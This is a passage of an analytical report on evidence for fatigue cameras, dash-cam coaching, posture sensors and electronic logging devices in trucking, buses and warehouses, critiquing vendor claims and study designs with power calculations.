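*Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues, 2009) reports the largest controlled test of a drowsiness alarm, using data that a US government project began collecting in 2002. The project covered 102 drivers from three trucking fleets over 2.4 million miles. A dashboard camera estimated PERCLOS, the share of time the eyes are closed, and warned drivers in the test group when it rose. A control group drove without the warnings.

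Drivers who got the warnings were less drowsy by the PERCLOS measure. They did not sleep longer or better, according to motion sensors, and they had no fewer safety-critical events (crashes, near-crashes and other traffic conflicts). Blanco and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the device had an "overall positive impact on driver safety", but in their summary they call its effect on performance in conflict situations inconclusive. The description in the summary fits the results better.

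The prototype was poor by current standards. It counted glances at the mirrors as eye closure and gave many false alerts. It also could not reliably find the eyes of the one driver who wore glasses, and the researchers left that driver out of the analysis. A better camera could fix all these faults.

It would not necessarily change how drivers responded to correct alerts. The researchers wanted them to stop driving, but drivers often phoned someone or rolled down a window instead. Drivers on a delivery run may have nowhere safe to park, and Blanco and colleagues warned that alerts drivers cannot act on lead to frustration. They expected some drivers to stop using the device, especially those who believed it was meant to shift blame to them after a crash. In interviews, trucking company managers also worried that drivers would expect the data to be used to punish or dismiss them.

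Newer systems have better cameras and also notify the employer, but the best-known study of one used a much weaker comparison than the old test.

### The Australian trucks

That Australian study supplied the event rates used earlier to calculate how many alerts would be correct. It used records from one large freight company between 2011 and 2015 and compared three periods. In the first, the cameras recorded fatigue events without alerting anyone. In the second, a voice or tone and a vibrating seat alerted the driver. In the third, the vendor's monitoring centre also notified the company's dispatchers immediately, and the company could send a replacement or tell the driver to take a break.

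| | Silent | Alarm only | Alarm and company told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue events per 1,000 hours | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
| Trips with at least one event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Fall from silent period, adjusted for hours driven | | 66% | 94% |

These effects are very large, and an earlier analysis of the same technology in South Africa found a similar one, a 93 percent fall. The Australian data cover more than a million hours of driving across 342 trucks.

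The silent period, however, covers only 16 trucks, because the company was still fitting the cameras. When the researchers analysed only those 16, the only trucks present in all three periods, the reductions were slightly bigger, at 69 and 97 percent, so the arrival of new trucks on other routes does not explain the result. But no parallel group of trucks stayed silent while the others got alarms, so the results combine the effect of the cameras with that of anything else that changed at the company between the periods. The company already had GPS tracking, speed management, driver education and health plans, and it introduced new fatigue and health information in 2011, as the silent period began. A haulier without these measures might get much less from the same device.

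The second row of the table is the most informative because it shows that the share of trips with at least one event fell by about 95 percent. Neither an alarm nor a follow-up call can prevent the event that triggers it. If the device worked only by waking drivers and getting them off the road, it would reduce repeat events within a trip but leave that share roughly unchanged. Most of the change must therefore have happened between trips, or before drivers' eyes closed. Drivers may have slept more, or stopped sooner when they felt tired because they knew a call would follow. The company may have used the data to change its rosters, which the researchers note was possible. Or drivers may have learned what the camera picks up.

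The researchers could not tell these explanations apart, because they did not know who was driving or what the company did after a call. They also did not record crashes, near-crashes or lane departures.

Seeing Machines, which makes Guardian, paid for the research through a contract with a university, and a company employee extracted the data. One of the researchers had become the company's chief scientific officer for human factors in 2014. The paper discloses these ties. The company's analysts also decided which events counted as fatigue in every period, and they knew which trucks were getting alarms. The researchers reasonably argue that under-reporting would have exposed the company to legal liability after a crash. It would take a great deal of bias to produce a 94 percent fall, but a moderate amount could still affect the comparison between alarms alone and alarms plus a phone call,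 which a fleet manager deciding what to buy would care about.

### Coaching without a comparison group

Bell and colleagues were partly checking a 2011 study by Hickman and Hanowski, which reported that risky driving fell by 37 percent at one long-haul carrier and 52 percent at another after drivers got warning lights and supervisors coached them using video. That four-month study had no control group and did not show whether the improvement lasted.

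Bell and colleagues' later trial suggests how much a study without a control group can overstate a programme's effect. Risky clips fell by 43 percent at the coached sites, which is between Hickman and Hanowski's two figures. They also fell by 22 percent at the control sites, where drivers got no individual feedback. Without the control sites, the whole 43 percent drop would have seemed to come from coaching.

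A longer study from Virginia Tech has the same gap. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Effectiveness of In-Cab Coaching for Trucking Fleets* (2022), it covered 354 drivers in seven fleets. Researchers measured one month of normal driving, nine months of monitoring and coaching, and two months after the system was withdrawn. The article gives figures for only two fleets. Serious events were down 64 percent in one and 37 percent in the other during the coaching, and down 73 and 69 percent in the two months afterwards. The continued improvement could mean that drivers had formed better habits or that something else was improving all along, and one month is a short baseline for telling the difference.

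Virginia Tech found less favourable results in a test it ran for the US truck safety regulator, reported in *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing Utilizing a Data Acquisition* (2016). The system had no camera. It warned drivers about speeding, unfastened seat belts and aggressive manoeuvres, and logged a speeding or belt violation only if the driver failed to correct it in time. Speeding violations fell by 37 percent and seat-belt violations by 56 percent between the baseline and the first two weeks with warnings, but safety-critical events did not fall.

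Part of that mismatch is unsurprising, since a seat belt protects a driver in a crash but doesn't prevent a near-miss. The speeding figure is harder to explain. A driver who slows down in time after a warning has no violation on file, so some of the fall may reflect shorter bursts of speeding rather than fewer. Either way, FMCSA's test shows how proxy outcomes can mislead, because a vendor could truthfully have advertised the first two numbers without mentioning the third.

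Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020) reports on the smallest study, of oil and gas workers in Colorado and Utah whose pickups at first carried hidden monitoring devices. Four of them then agreed to weekly scores and coaching. Their speeding fell by about 60 percent and their aggressive driving by about half. Four volunteers cannot show much, particularly when they know they are being watched. But the devices also showed that workers drove an average of 147.5 miles to each well site, which added almost three hours to a working day that already averaged 12.5. Most worked seven such days in a row. Coaching could make them drive more gently, but it did not shorten the 15-hour day.

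### London's buses

London has spent seven years on the same problem, and its case involves work schedules as well as cameras. Transport for London (TfL), the transport authority that pays private companies to run the city's buses, commissioned *Bus Driver Fatigue Final Report* (Filtness, Anund and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2019) to find out how tired drivers were and why. According to the London Assembly's *Assembly response to bus driver fatigue report* (2019), 21 percent of the drivers surveyed had to fight sleepiness two or three times a week, and drivers were working extra hours because of low pay. Thirty-six percent had had a close call because of tiredness in the previous 12 months, a figure the chair of the Assembly's transport committee called far too high.

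TfL responded by requiring bus companies to set up systems for managing fatigue and by offering them £500,000 for new ideas. Unite (2026), the union that represents many of the drivers, later found through a freedom of information request that the money paid for ten projects, eight of them about fatigue. One depot got two sleep pods, which drivers refused to enter and which are now used for storage. Another project fitted buses with an eye-scanning device that vibrated the seat when it classified the driver as tired. The device was removed after the pandemic.

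In January 2023 TfL advertised for consultants to run a larger trial of fatigue detection across several bus companies and measure whether it reduced fatigue (TfL, 2024). It hired TRL, a transport research company. In *Driver fatigue*, a conference talk by one speaker from each organisation, Castle and Lynam describe a six-month trial on more than 450 buses at all eight London operators, with measurements before and after and a comparison group. They call it the largest trial of its kind in the world. TfL's own papers put the number of buses at about 400.

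This study has the design the field needs, with a modern camera, a comparison group and no vendor in charge, but its results are not public. The announcement of the talk promises insights into effectiveness but gives no figures. TfL's *Bus Safety Overview* (2025), a paper for its safety panel, reported that independent analysts were still working on the data to find the routes, times of day and companies where fatigue was worst. An evaluation of London's bus safety measures, published by TfL (2026), has chapters on cameras that replace mirrors, speed limiting and warning sounds for pedestrians, but none on fatigue detection.

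TfL went ahead anyway. Its new safety standard, published on 2 June 2026, sets requirements for buses entering service in 2027, 2030 and 2033 (Halford, 2026, *Transport for London unveils phase two of Bus Safety Standard*). Sensors or cameras will track eye movements, blinking and head position, and the driver will get a visual, sound and vibration warning. TfL wants the system to work from 5 kilometres an hour, while national rules start at 20. According to the British Safety Council's *TfL to roll out anti-fatigue eye-tracking tech on London Buses*, the operator's control team will also receive each alert in near real time, so that a controller can check whether the driver is fit to continue. A dashboard will show fatigue by route, time of day and shift pattern.

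TfL has presumably seen the trial's results and may have good reasons for its decision. Outsiders have to take that on trust.

Two weeks later Unite called TfL's earlier fatigue projects "insulting". The union argues that such schemes leave drivers to manage their own tiredness, when the causes are short breaks between shifts, timetables that force overtime, and managers who discipline people for admitting they are tired. It wants at least 12 hours between duties and consistent start times. Its statement was about the £500,000 fund and did not mention the new standard, but the objection applies to both.

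Unite's *London bus driver fatigue putting drivers and public at risk* (2026) reports that 48 percent of drivers had a close call due to fatigue in the past year, based on more than 2,000 responses from members at the end of 2025. The 2019 figure was 36 percent, but the two figures do not show a trend because union members who choose to answer a survey about fatigue may well be more tired than drivers in general. Two-thirds of the Unite respondents said they frequently lacked the time to finish journeys on schedule. Drivers also told the union that working 13 days with one day off was common.

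Most drivers (83 percent) feared discipline, lost earnings or lost overtime if they told their employer they were tired, which is important for any fatigue camera. TfL expects the new alerts to start "supportive conversations" with drivers, and it had managers trained for these during the trial. But if most drivers expect punishment, automatic reports from a camera could feel like being forced to admit they were tired.

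TfL's position is more reasonable than Unite allows. The director of buses told ActonW3, a local news site, that fatigue detection is part of a wider programme that includes fair work schedules. In a written reply, the Greater London Authority promised to analyse the trial data by roster and route so that bus companies could deal with the causes of fatigue. The dashboard in the new standard could serve the same purpose for years. But the standard applies to vehicles, so it can require operators to buy cameras but not to lengthen the gap between shifts. TfL would have to require that through its contracts. The London Assembly's *Transport safety report* had already called for new research on shift lengths and rotas. A commentary in routeone, a trade magazine for bus and coach operators, made much the same point as the union, arguing that another sensor cannot solve fatigue by itself.

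### The device or the supervisor?

Most of the reduction in risky driving comes from coaching by a supervisor. The lights in Bell and colleagues' trial made no clear difference until a person also coached the driver, and the Virginia Tech study of seven fleets found that coaching worked better within a week of the event and less well when it was sporadic. Andrew Miller, who worked on the oilfield study, told Claims Journal that the systems "weren't necessarily effective on their own" and that behaviour changed once there was some accountability. Hickman similarly wrote in Heavy Duty Trucking that simply installing DriveCam, a commercial event recorder, would not produce the results he had found. The supplier agreed, but it had a commercial interest because it sold the recorder with a coaching programme.

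Supervisors still need the device because truck drivers work alone, and without a recording a manager learns only after a crash that the driver was using a phone. None of these studies tested coaching without monitoring, so they don't show how much a good supervisor could achieve by occasionally riding along.

A supervisor can persuade a driver to put the phone away, but coaching can reduce fatigue only if the driver has been wasting time that could have gone on rest. Drivers in the old US test slept no better for having an alarm. A manager can respond to fatigue by stopping the trip, sending a replacement or changing the shift. The Australian company had those powers, and the monitoring centre called to prompt it. That is probably why the biggest fall came when the company was told, but nobody outside it knows which of the powers it used.

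The strongest evidence for coaching comes from supervisors talking to drivers in private, and it does not show that an app would do as well. Vendors launched automated coaching in 2026, but they were linking it to human coaching well before that. In 2020 an executive at eDriving, whose app assigns training to Amazon's delivery drivers, told Claims Journal that the oilfield findings matched his company's approach. An automated coach might have one advantage, since it would reach the 12 percent of drivers whom supervisors in Bell and colleagues' study never coached. It could remind a tired driver to rest, but a manager would still decide when the next shift starts.

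## Do crashes and injuries fall too?

Very few researchers have checked whether AI safety tools reduce crashes and injuries. Jetha, Bakhtari and colleagues (2025), in *Do occupational health and safety tools that utilize artificial intelligence*, searched articles published since 2018 for studies that measured the effect of these tools on worker injuries, illnesses or deaths against any kind of comparison group. Two of the 1,255 articles they found met the criteria.

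Jetha and colleagues graded one of the two studies medium quality. It tested a chatbot on 94 engineers and clerical workers in Japan. For 12 weeks, about half of them got a daily phone message with a one-minute exercise, while the rest did a three-minute routine in a work break. The share with severe neck, shoulder or back symptoms fell from 77 to 33 percent in the chatbot group and from 76 to 67 percent in the other group. The workers rated their own pain, and all of them did white-collar work. Jetha and colleagues graded the second study low quality and left it out of their analysis, and they didn't name it or say what it tested.

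The search rules used by Jetha and colleagues explain some of the scarcity of evidence. They excluded company reports, pilot studies and any tool whose makers did not explicitly call it AI, and the databases they list cover medicine, psychology, social science and business but not transport. Even so, about a tenth of the articles they rejected after reading in full examined an AI safety tool for workplaces but had no data on injury or illness. They concluded that it may be too early to recommend such tools widely. *Artificial intelligence in the workplace* (Jetha, Crouch and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, sets out the plan for a "living" review, which researchers keep updating as new studies appear.

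### How many miles it would take

Truck crashes are rare enough that chance can hide a real improvement. This makes trucking harder to study than it should be, given that police and regulators record serious crashes and fleets know how far their trucks drive.

Suppose that trucks without cameras crash once per million miles and that cameras prevent a fifth of those crashes. A study follows one group of trucks with cameras and one without. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, each group has to drive this far:

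M = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)²

Here λ₁ is the crash rate without cameras and λ₂ the rate with them. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent if the cameras do nothing. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real (80 percent power). With rates of 1 and 0.8 per million miles, each group needs 7.85 × 1.8 ÷ 0.04, or about 353 million miles. That is about 3,500 trucks each driving 100,000 miles in one year.

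The rate of one crash per million miles is an assumption. If the true rate is half as high, the trucks have to drive twice as far, but the study still has to observe about 353 crashes in the group without cameras and 283 in the group with them.

A study of deaths would need roughly 100 times the mileage of a study of crashes, or some 36 billion miles in each group, because deaths are much rarer. Camden, Medina-Flintsch and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Large-Truck Technology and Engineering to Realize Safety Gains*, give US government figures for 2015, when large trucks were involved in 414,958 crashes that injured 116,000 people and killed 4,067. That is one death for every 102 crashes.

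The size of the effect matters even more than the crash rate:

| If cameras really cut crashes by | Miles needed in each group | Trucks needed in each group for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 billion | 14,900 |
| 20% | 353 million | 3,500 |
| 37% | 93 million | 930 |
| 73% | 19 million | 190 |

The controlled tests of alerts and coaching were far too small to show whether crashes fell. The old US test of a drowsiness alarm covered 2.4 million miles, in which its drivers would have had two or three crashes at the assumed rate. Researchers can get enough miles when a rule changes a whole industry at once, as they did after the United States made electronic logging devices compulsory. But US fleets mostly decide for themselves whether to buy cameras.

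A real study would probably need more miles than the table shows. Supervisors coach everyone at a depot, so researchers would have to assign whole depots to each group, and crashes at the same depot share causes, such as a bad junction or a careless manager. Some crashes are also the other motorist's fault. If cameras prevent a fifth of the crashes that truck drivers cause, and truck drivers cause half of all crashes, the total falls by only 10 percent, and detecting that takes four times as many miles as detecting a 20 percent fall.

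The bottom row is awkward for vendors because it implies that a one-year controlled trial with fewer than 400 trucks could detect a 73 percent cut in crashes, the reduction one vendor's figures suggest.

### Samsara's 73 percent

That figure comes from a report that Samsara (2025) released in October 2025, covering more than 2,600 fleets with at least 175 vehicles each. Samsara compared crashes per million miles in customers' first full month on its platform with the rate in their thirtieth month. The 73 percent applies only to fleets that used the full package of cameras, alerts and coaching:

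| Samsara customers with at least 175 vehicles | Fall in crash rate by month 30 |
|---|---|
| Road-facing cameras only | 19% |
| All fleets | 37% |
| Cameras facing both the road and the driver | 39% |
| Both cameras, in-cab alerts and coaching | 73% |

Samsara says its statistical analysis shows association, not causation. But in its marketing, *How effective are AI dash cams in accident prevention?* calls the cameras "highly effective" and cites the report as showing that the company's AI helps reduce crash rates by nearly 75 percent.

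The first problem is that the fleets in month 1 and month 30 may be mostly different companies. Samsara used crash data from January 2023 to June 2025, which is exactly 30 months, so only fleets that started in January 2023 could contribute both a first and a thirtieth month. Fleets that started earlier appear only in the month 30 figure, and fleets that started later appear only in the month 1 baseline. Samsara's description of its method may be wrong, since it includes customers who bought as late as December 2025, two months after the report came out. But if Samsara did what it describes, the 73 percent figure is mainly a comparison of early customers with later ones.

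The mix of industries matters because crash rates differ widely between them. In the same report, crash rates are 106 percent above the overall rate for mining, oil and gas fleets and 31 percent below it for transport and warehousing fleets. If mining, oil and gas fleets drove half the miles in month 1 and a tenth in month 30, with transport and warehousing fleets driving the rest, the combined crash rate would fall by 40 percent without any fleet becoming safer. A shift that large is unlikely, but the published method includes no adjustment for industry.

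Customers also leave. A fleet that cancelled after a year because the cameras were not helping would have no thirtieth month to report.

#### Who buys the full package

Fleets that buy every feature and use it for years probably differ from other fleets in ways that affect crashes. Researchers call this selection. A company whose safety manager has time to coach drivers is more likely to turn coaching on, and that manager may also be checking tyres, firing reckless drivers and turning down impossible delivery times. Samsara's head of insights, Kelly Soderlund, gives a similar explanation in James Menzies's Trucknews article *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams*. Asked why large fleets gained most, Soderlund says they are better at standardisation and enforcement and have more resources.

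Crashes can fall over 30 months for reasons other than the cameras. Fleets replace old trucks with new ones that may brake automatically, insurers demand new training, and freight volumes sometimes drop. Samsara's report has no comparison group of fleets without its products to account for these changes.

The US government gives each trucking company safety scores that rank it against its peers, using inspections, crash reports and investigations. Samsara compared its customers' scores over the 30 months before they joined and the 30 months after. Scores improved by 43 percent for unsafe driving and 35 percent for vehicle maintenance. The largest improvement, 83 percent, was for drugs and alcohol, which is a useful check because a dash cam can hardly affect that category.

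These percentages describe what Samsara calls "improving customers", which seems to leave out customers whose scores got worse. Nothing suggests that Samsara filtered the crash figures in the same way. But the 83 percent improvement came from either this filter or some wider change in how the companies were run, with little help from a camera, and such a change could also explain the fall in crashes. Menzies reports the figure as an 83 percent reduction in the use of drugs and alcohol, a much stronger claim than a better score.

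Samsara also describes a correlation of −0.85 between crash rates and months on the platform as a strong decline. But a correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how far they fall. In Samsara's data, phone use fell by 96 percent but had a correlation of only −0.53, because nearly all of the drop came in the first six months. Speeding fell by 23 percent and had a correlation of −0.90. Any steady decline, including one that affected every truck in the country, would produce a strong negative correlation.

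#### A fairer reading

The comparison between camera types is more informative than the headline number because both groups of fleets bought cameras from the same company and were compared over roughly the same years. Crash rates fell to 81 percent of their starting level in fleets with only road-facing cameras and to 61 percent in fleets whose cameras also faced the driver. Driver-facing cameras were therefore associated with a crash rate about a quarter lower, relative to the starting level (0.61/0.81 ≈ 0.75). That is close to the reduction in risky clips at the coached sites in Bell and colleagues' trial, after allowing for the control sites.

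A quarter is far more believable than 73 percent, but still probably too high. Many drivers dislike cameras pointed at them, so a company that installs them anyway is likely to be stricter about safety in general.

Samsara could answer much of this question. Its 2,600 fleets have at least 455,000 vehicles in total, and detecting a 20 percent effect takes about 7,000 trucks driving 100,000 miles a year. Large fleets usually install equipment depot by depot. If a carrier randomly chose which depots went first, the depots still waiting would serve as a control group, and none would go without cameras for long.

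### A bad year and the year after

Another error, regression to the mean, affects almost every before-and-after comparison that a fleet or vendor reports. An unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nothing has changed. For example, a fleet that averages 10 crashes a year might have 15 one year and buy cameras after its insurer complains. If it has 10 crashes the next year, the safety manager will report a 33 percent fall, though the cameras may have done nothing.

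If crashes occur at random, about one in twelve fleets that average 10 crashes a year will have 15 or more in any given year. Among 2,600 such fleets, that would be about 217. Those fleets would average 16 crashes in the bad year and 10 in the next, so a vendor that sold cameras to all of them after the bad year could truthfully report that crashes fell by 38 percent, even if the cameras had no effect.

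Samsara's report mostly avoids this problem because it starts counting after the purchase, when a bad year is already over. This may even hide some benefit, since drivers could improve during the first month.

The vendor Samsara's customer stories page lists companies whose accidents fell by 22 percent (Werner Enterprises), 29 percent (the City of El Paso), 40 percent (Collins Trucking) and 92 percent (Coach USA, for preventable accidents), mostly without saying which periods it compared. It also lists a 200 percent reduction in incidents at Coshocton Trucking, which is impossible because incidents can't fall by more than 100 percent. A vendor with thousands of customers will always find some whose crashes fell sharply, and it has no reason to publish the others.

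### The industry's own study

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's non-profit research organisation, is collecting the crash counts that most studies lack. In June 2026 it invited trucking companies to send in their data by 24 July (ATRI, 2026), but it had not published results by late November.

ATRI's *Driver-Facing Camera Data Collection Form* (2026) collects figures from companies that have fitted driver-facing cameras to at least 98 percent of their trucks, covering a year before the cameras and a year with them. The figures include total miles, the number of crashes that killed or injured someone or required a tow truck, and how many of these crashes the federal regulator judged non-preventable. Companies also report when they adopted nine other safety technologies, including automatic braking and speed limiters, and whether they use the footage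 for coaching, discipline or both. A separate survey covers companies without driver-facing cameras.

The study could be large enough to detect a 20 percent fall in crashes. If crashes of this severity happen once per million miles, companies with 3,500 trucks between them would drive enough miles, and large carriers have fleets of that size. ATRI could also separate the effect of cameras from that of automatic braking, and compare companies that coach drivers with companies that punish them, which would be new.

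ATRI's baseline is weak because it covers only the most recent year before the cameras arrived, which could be unusually bad if crashes prompted the purchase. The survey of companies without cameras will show whether crashes were falling across the industry, but it won't correct for a bad baseline year unless ATRI matches companies that had similar crash records beforehand. Asking for three or four earlier years would have shown whether the baseline was unusual.

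Participation is voluntary, so companies that are pleased with their cameras may be more willing to fill in a long form. ATRI also says it aims to assess how the cameras "can positively impact" safety, which assumes part of the answer.

No controlled crash study from 2025 or 2026 has surfaced. For *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?*, Hazarika, Scott and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 managers and followed up with drivers. They conclude that the technology can help reduce safety incidents, particularly when managers coach well. Researchers can use interviews like these to learn why one company gets more from its cameras than another, but not to measure how many crashes the cameras prevented.

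### Lives saved in a model

Nobody has counted enough crashes to measure lives saved, so the best-known estimates come from models. Lytx commissioned one from Virginia Tech, which estimated that Lytx's DriveCam system could save 801 lives and prevent 39,066 injuries a year in the United States (Lockridge, 2014, *Study Says Video-Based Safety System Could Cut Fatalities 20%*).

The researchers, led by Jeffrey Hickman, started with national crash data for 2010 to 2012. They removed crashes that a truck or bus driver could not have prevented, such as those caused by another motorist, the weather or a mechanical failure. That left 10,648 fatal crashes and 213,000 injury crashes. They used the results of Hickman's earlier trial in two trucking fleets to estimate how many of these the system would have prevented.

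The result depends on several assumptions:

- Every truck and bus over 10,000 pounds has the system.
- Every company follows the coaching programme as designed.
- Two fleets that volunteered for a trial represent all the others.
- A fall in recorded risky driving produces a corresponding fall in crashes.

The last assumption is the weakest, because risky driving is only a proxy for crashes. The two-fleet trial also had no control group, so the system probably didn't cause all of the improvement used in the model.

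A spokeswoman for the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, said the estimate relied on "faulty methodology". The head of the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, thought it could be a model for other research and pointed out that other motorists cause most serious truck crashes.

#### What cameras would have to achieve

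The second model is more cautious. In 2017 Camden and colleagues, also at Virginia Tech, compared costs and benefits for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity funded largely by American motoring clubs. They assumed that video monitoring prevents either 20 percent or 52.2 percent of the crashes in which the truck driver made an error. The six-member panel that recommended both rates came from a trucking company, an insurer, two federal bodies, a technology vendor and a safety consultancy, and included no one representing drivers.

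Neither rate comes from a controlled count of crashes. The 52.2 percent is the fall in risky events at one of Hickman's two fleets. The panel based the 20 percent partly on trucking companies' own estimates and partly on earlier research. Camden and colleagues cite a 20 percent reduction in fatal crashes and a 35.5 percent reduction in injury crashes as findings of "empirical studies", but the figures match the results of the model that Lytx paid for. Much of both estimates therefore rests on risky-driving data from two fleets. Vendors claimed much larger reductions in crashes, from 61 to 80 percent, in case studies that Camden and colleagues found online. Samsara's 73 percent, from eight years later, is in the same range.

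The cost figures still show how well cameras would have to work to be worth buying. Camden and colleagues calculated that if every large truck had a system at average cost, the benefits to society would be 4.51 times the costs at the higher rate and 1.73 times at the lower one. The benefits rise in proportion to the share of crashes prevented, so the system would break even at about 12 percent. With a lower value of $5.3 million for each life saved, it would break even at between 18 and 19 percent.

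Cameras could therefore be worth buying even if they are far less effective than vendors claim. But a study able to detect a 12 percent fall would need about a billion miles in each group, even if it counted only crashes involving driver error and these happened once per million miles. No study has come close to that size, so a fleet that buys cameras today is betting that the real effect is above the break-even point.

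Cameras might also save drivers' lives without preventing crashes, by getting more of them to wear seat belts. Del Lisk, a Lytx vice president, told Lockridge that about 30 percent of drivers in a new customer's fleet often drive without a seat belt, and that the figure usually drops to almost zero once coaching begins. Lisk was selling the product, but the effect is plausible, and Bell and colleagues also saw belt use rise during coaching. A belted driver may survive a rollover that would have killed an unbelted one, so there could be fewer deaths and injuries in the same number of crashes. ATRI's form counts fatal, injury and tow-away crashes separately, so its data might show this.

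### Posture sensors in warehouses

Warehouse injuries are much more common than road deaths. According to GAO, US warehouse workers suffered strains and other musculoskeletal injuries at almost five times the rate for all private industry in 2021 and 2022. A warehouse employer could therefore collect enough cases to tell whether a posture sensor prevents injuries far sooner than a trucking company could tell whether a camera prevents deaths.

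GAO found limited evidence that the sensors improve safety. It reviewed five case studies from one manufacturer, which reported fewer risky bends and no injuries over three to five months. None gave the injury rate before the sensors were introduced or randomly assigned some workers to go without them, and the manufacturers GAO spoke to could not supply the underlying data.

A trial with zero injuries may be very weak evidence that monitoring prevents them. Suppose 50 workers wear sensors for four months in a warehouse where 3 in every 100 workers are normally injured each year. Even if the sensors have no effect, the expected number of injuries is 0.5, and the chance of having none is 61 percent.

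Two companies told GAO that they had tried the sensors and stopped using them. One, a warehouse operator, compared six months with sensors to six months without and saw no change in its injury rate. This was a fairer test than the manufacturer's case studies, but a six-month test at one company could easily miss a modest benefit, just as the case studies could easily show one that doesn't exist. A warehouse with 1,000 workers and the same injury rate would expect 15 injuries in six months, but detecting a 20 percent fall takes about 353 injuries in the group without sensors.

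Injuries that develop slowly are also hard to study. One person GAO interviewed said a back injury serious enough for a compensation claim may take five to ten years to develop and may have begun before the worker put on a sensor. A trial of a few months would then mostly measure damage from earlier years. GAO heard that studies need to run for several years, and found that none exist.

Manufacturers disagree about how the sensors should help. Some told GAO that the best way to change workers' habits is for the sensor to buzz when they bend badly. Another left the buzz out because it expected workers to ignore it and saw little evidence that it changes behaviour for long. Instead, a safety specialist studies the readings and changes the job. This is more promising because it can lead to a lift table that removes the need to bend, although a company that already knows which task needs a lift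 table can buy one without using sensors.

### Less muscle strain, few injury counts

In *Wearable Assistive Devices for Proactive Management of Socio-Technical System Risks*, Akylbek, Abdibattayeva and colleagues (2026) review 176 studies published between 2010 and 2025. They report that wearable assistive devices reduced muscle activity by 15 to 45 percent during manual tasks, but describe the evidence that the devices reduce injuries as limited and indirect.

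The reductions in muscle activity come from exoskeletons and similar supports, which take some of the load off the shoulders or back. A posture sensor only measures the load. The review groups both as wearable assistive devices, so a sensor vendor could quote the 45 percent figure for a product that does not reduce muscle activity.

Most of the studies were also short or done in a laboratory. Akylbek and colleagues count 80 laboratory experiments, 64 short field studies and pilots, and 24 longer field studies and randomised trials. The rest were reviews. Many of the short studies had no control group and lasted under three months. In logistics and warehousing, the benefits gradually shrank over 24 weeks.

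GAO describes one longer test of exoskeletons, an 18-month study at a car plant. Workers with arm supports made fewer medical visits for arm and shoulder problems than a control group. But more than a third of the workers in each group dropped out, some because they lost interest. That makes the result hard to trust, since the workers who stayed may be those the device suited.

Akylbek and colleagues argue that the injury evidence is weak because accidents have many causes, and a physical improvement in one worker affects injury rates only through behaviour and organisation. That explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from their evidence that the technology has no shortcoming, as they also claim. A device that eases muscles and prevents no injuries would produce the same pattern of results.

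### Heat and haul trucks

GAO assessed only posture sensors and exoskeletons in manufacturing and warehousing, so its findings provide little evidence about heat sensors on building sites or fatigue cameras in mining trucks.

A heat sensor should be easier to evaluate than a posture sensor because heat illness develops within hours, so a trial doesn't have to wait years for the outcome. By the same formula, a trial that could detect a halving of cases would need about 47 cases among workers whose sensors record silently and half as many among those who get alerts. A contractor could alternate silent recording and alerts week by week, as long as everyone got the same water, shade and rest breaks throughout. Medical staff would have to diagnose the cases, which nobody did in the smartwatch study in Dammam.

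Mining companies can test the cameras more easily than hauliers because the same company controls the trucks, the roads and the shifts. It could fit the cameras in one pit first and use another as the comparison. But detecting a 20 percent fall still takes 353 accidents in the comparison group, more than any mine should ever have. Mining companies would have to pool their accident records, including those of companies that tried the cameras and gave them up. Otherwise they will have to rely on fatigue events, as the Australian truck study did.

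## How do workers and firms adapt to being measured?

Fatigue events are much easier to collect than accident records, but also easier to influence. Drivers can lower the count by covering the camera lens, and managers can do so by raising the alert threshold, without making the truck safer.

The best evidence on how people respond to measurement comes from electronic logging devices, which the US government began requiring in nearly all semi-trucks on December 18, 2017. The devices take driving hours from the engine and use no cameras, biometrics or AI. The mandate put thousands of small companies under new monitoring on a single date, while some of the largest had used the devices for years, so researchers could compare the two groups.

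### The logging mandate

US truckers may drive for at most 11 hours a day, within a 14-hour window. Drivers could falsify paper logbooks fairly easily, and the government expected electronic logging devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by enforcing the limits.

Supply chain researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested that expectation in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021). According to a summary by Walton College, the University of Arkansas business school where Balthrop worked, they analysed four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. They looked for changes among small carriers that did not also occur in a control group of eight large carriers, which had installed the devices years earlier.

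After the mandate, single-truck carriers had 43 percent fewer violations of the hours rules but 26 percent more violations for unsafe driving, which covers speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. Crashes among small carriers did not fall. The behaviour the device measured improved while risky behaviour it did not measure got worse, a pattern called displacement.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller published the raw figures from an earlier version of the study in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* They compare roughly the first eight months of 2017 with the same months of 2018:

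| Change in weekly average | Single-truck carriers | Carriers with 2–6 trucks | Large carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-driving violations | +43.4% | +18.6% | +6.5% |
| Crashes | +11.6% | About the same as single-truck carriers | Slight fall, not statistically significant |

The 43.4 percent rise is larger than the published 26 percent partly because it isn't adjusted for the control group, large carriers, whose violations rose 6.5 percent. Relative to large carriers, single-truck carriers' violations rose by about 35 percent (1.434 ÷ 1.065). The published model presumably adjusts for other factors as well.

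The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* (2021) reports an 11.6 percent increase in crashes without explaining that the figure compares raw counts. Small carriers may have had more crashes in 2018 because they hauled more freight. The researchers tried to adjust for this with an index of national freight spending and the federal register of carriers, but neither measures how many miles small carriers drove. With these adjustments, they still found no improvement in small carriers' crashes relative to large ones, but only "some evidence" of an increase. The evidence that crashes did not fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they rose by 11.6 percent.

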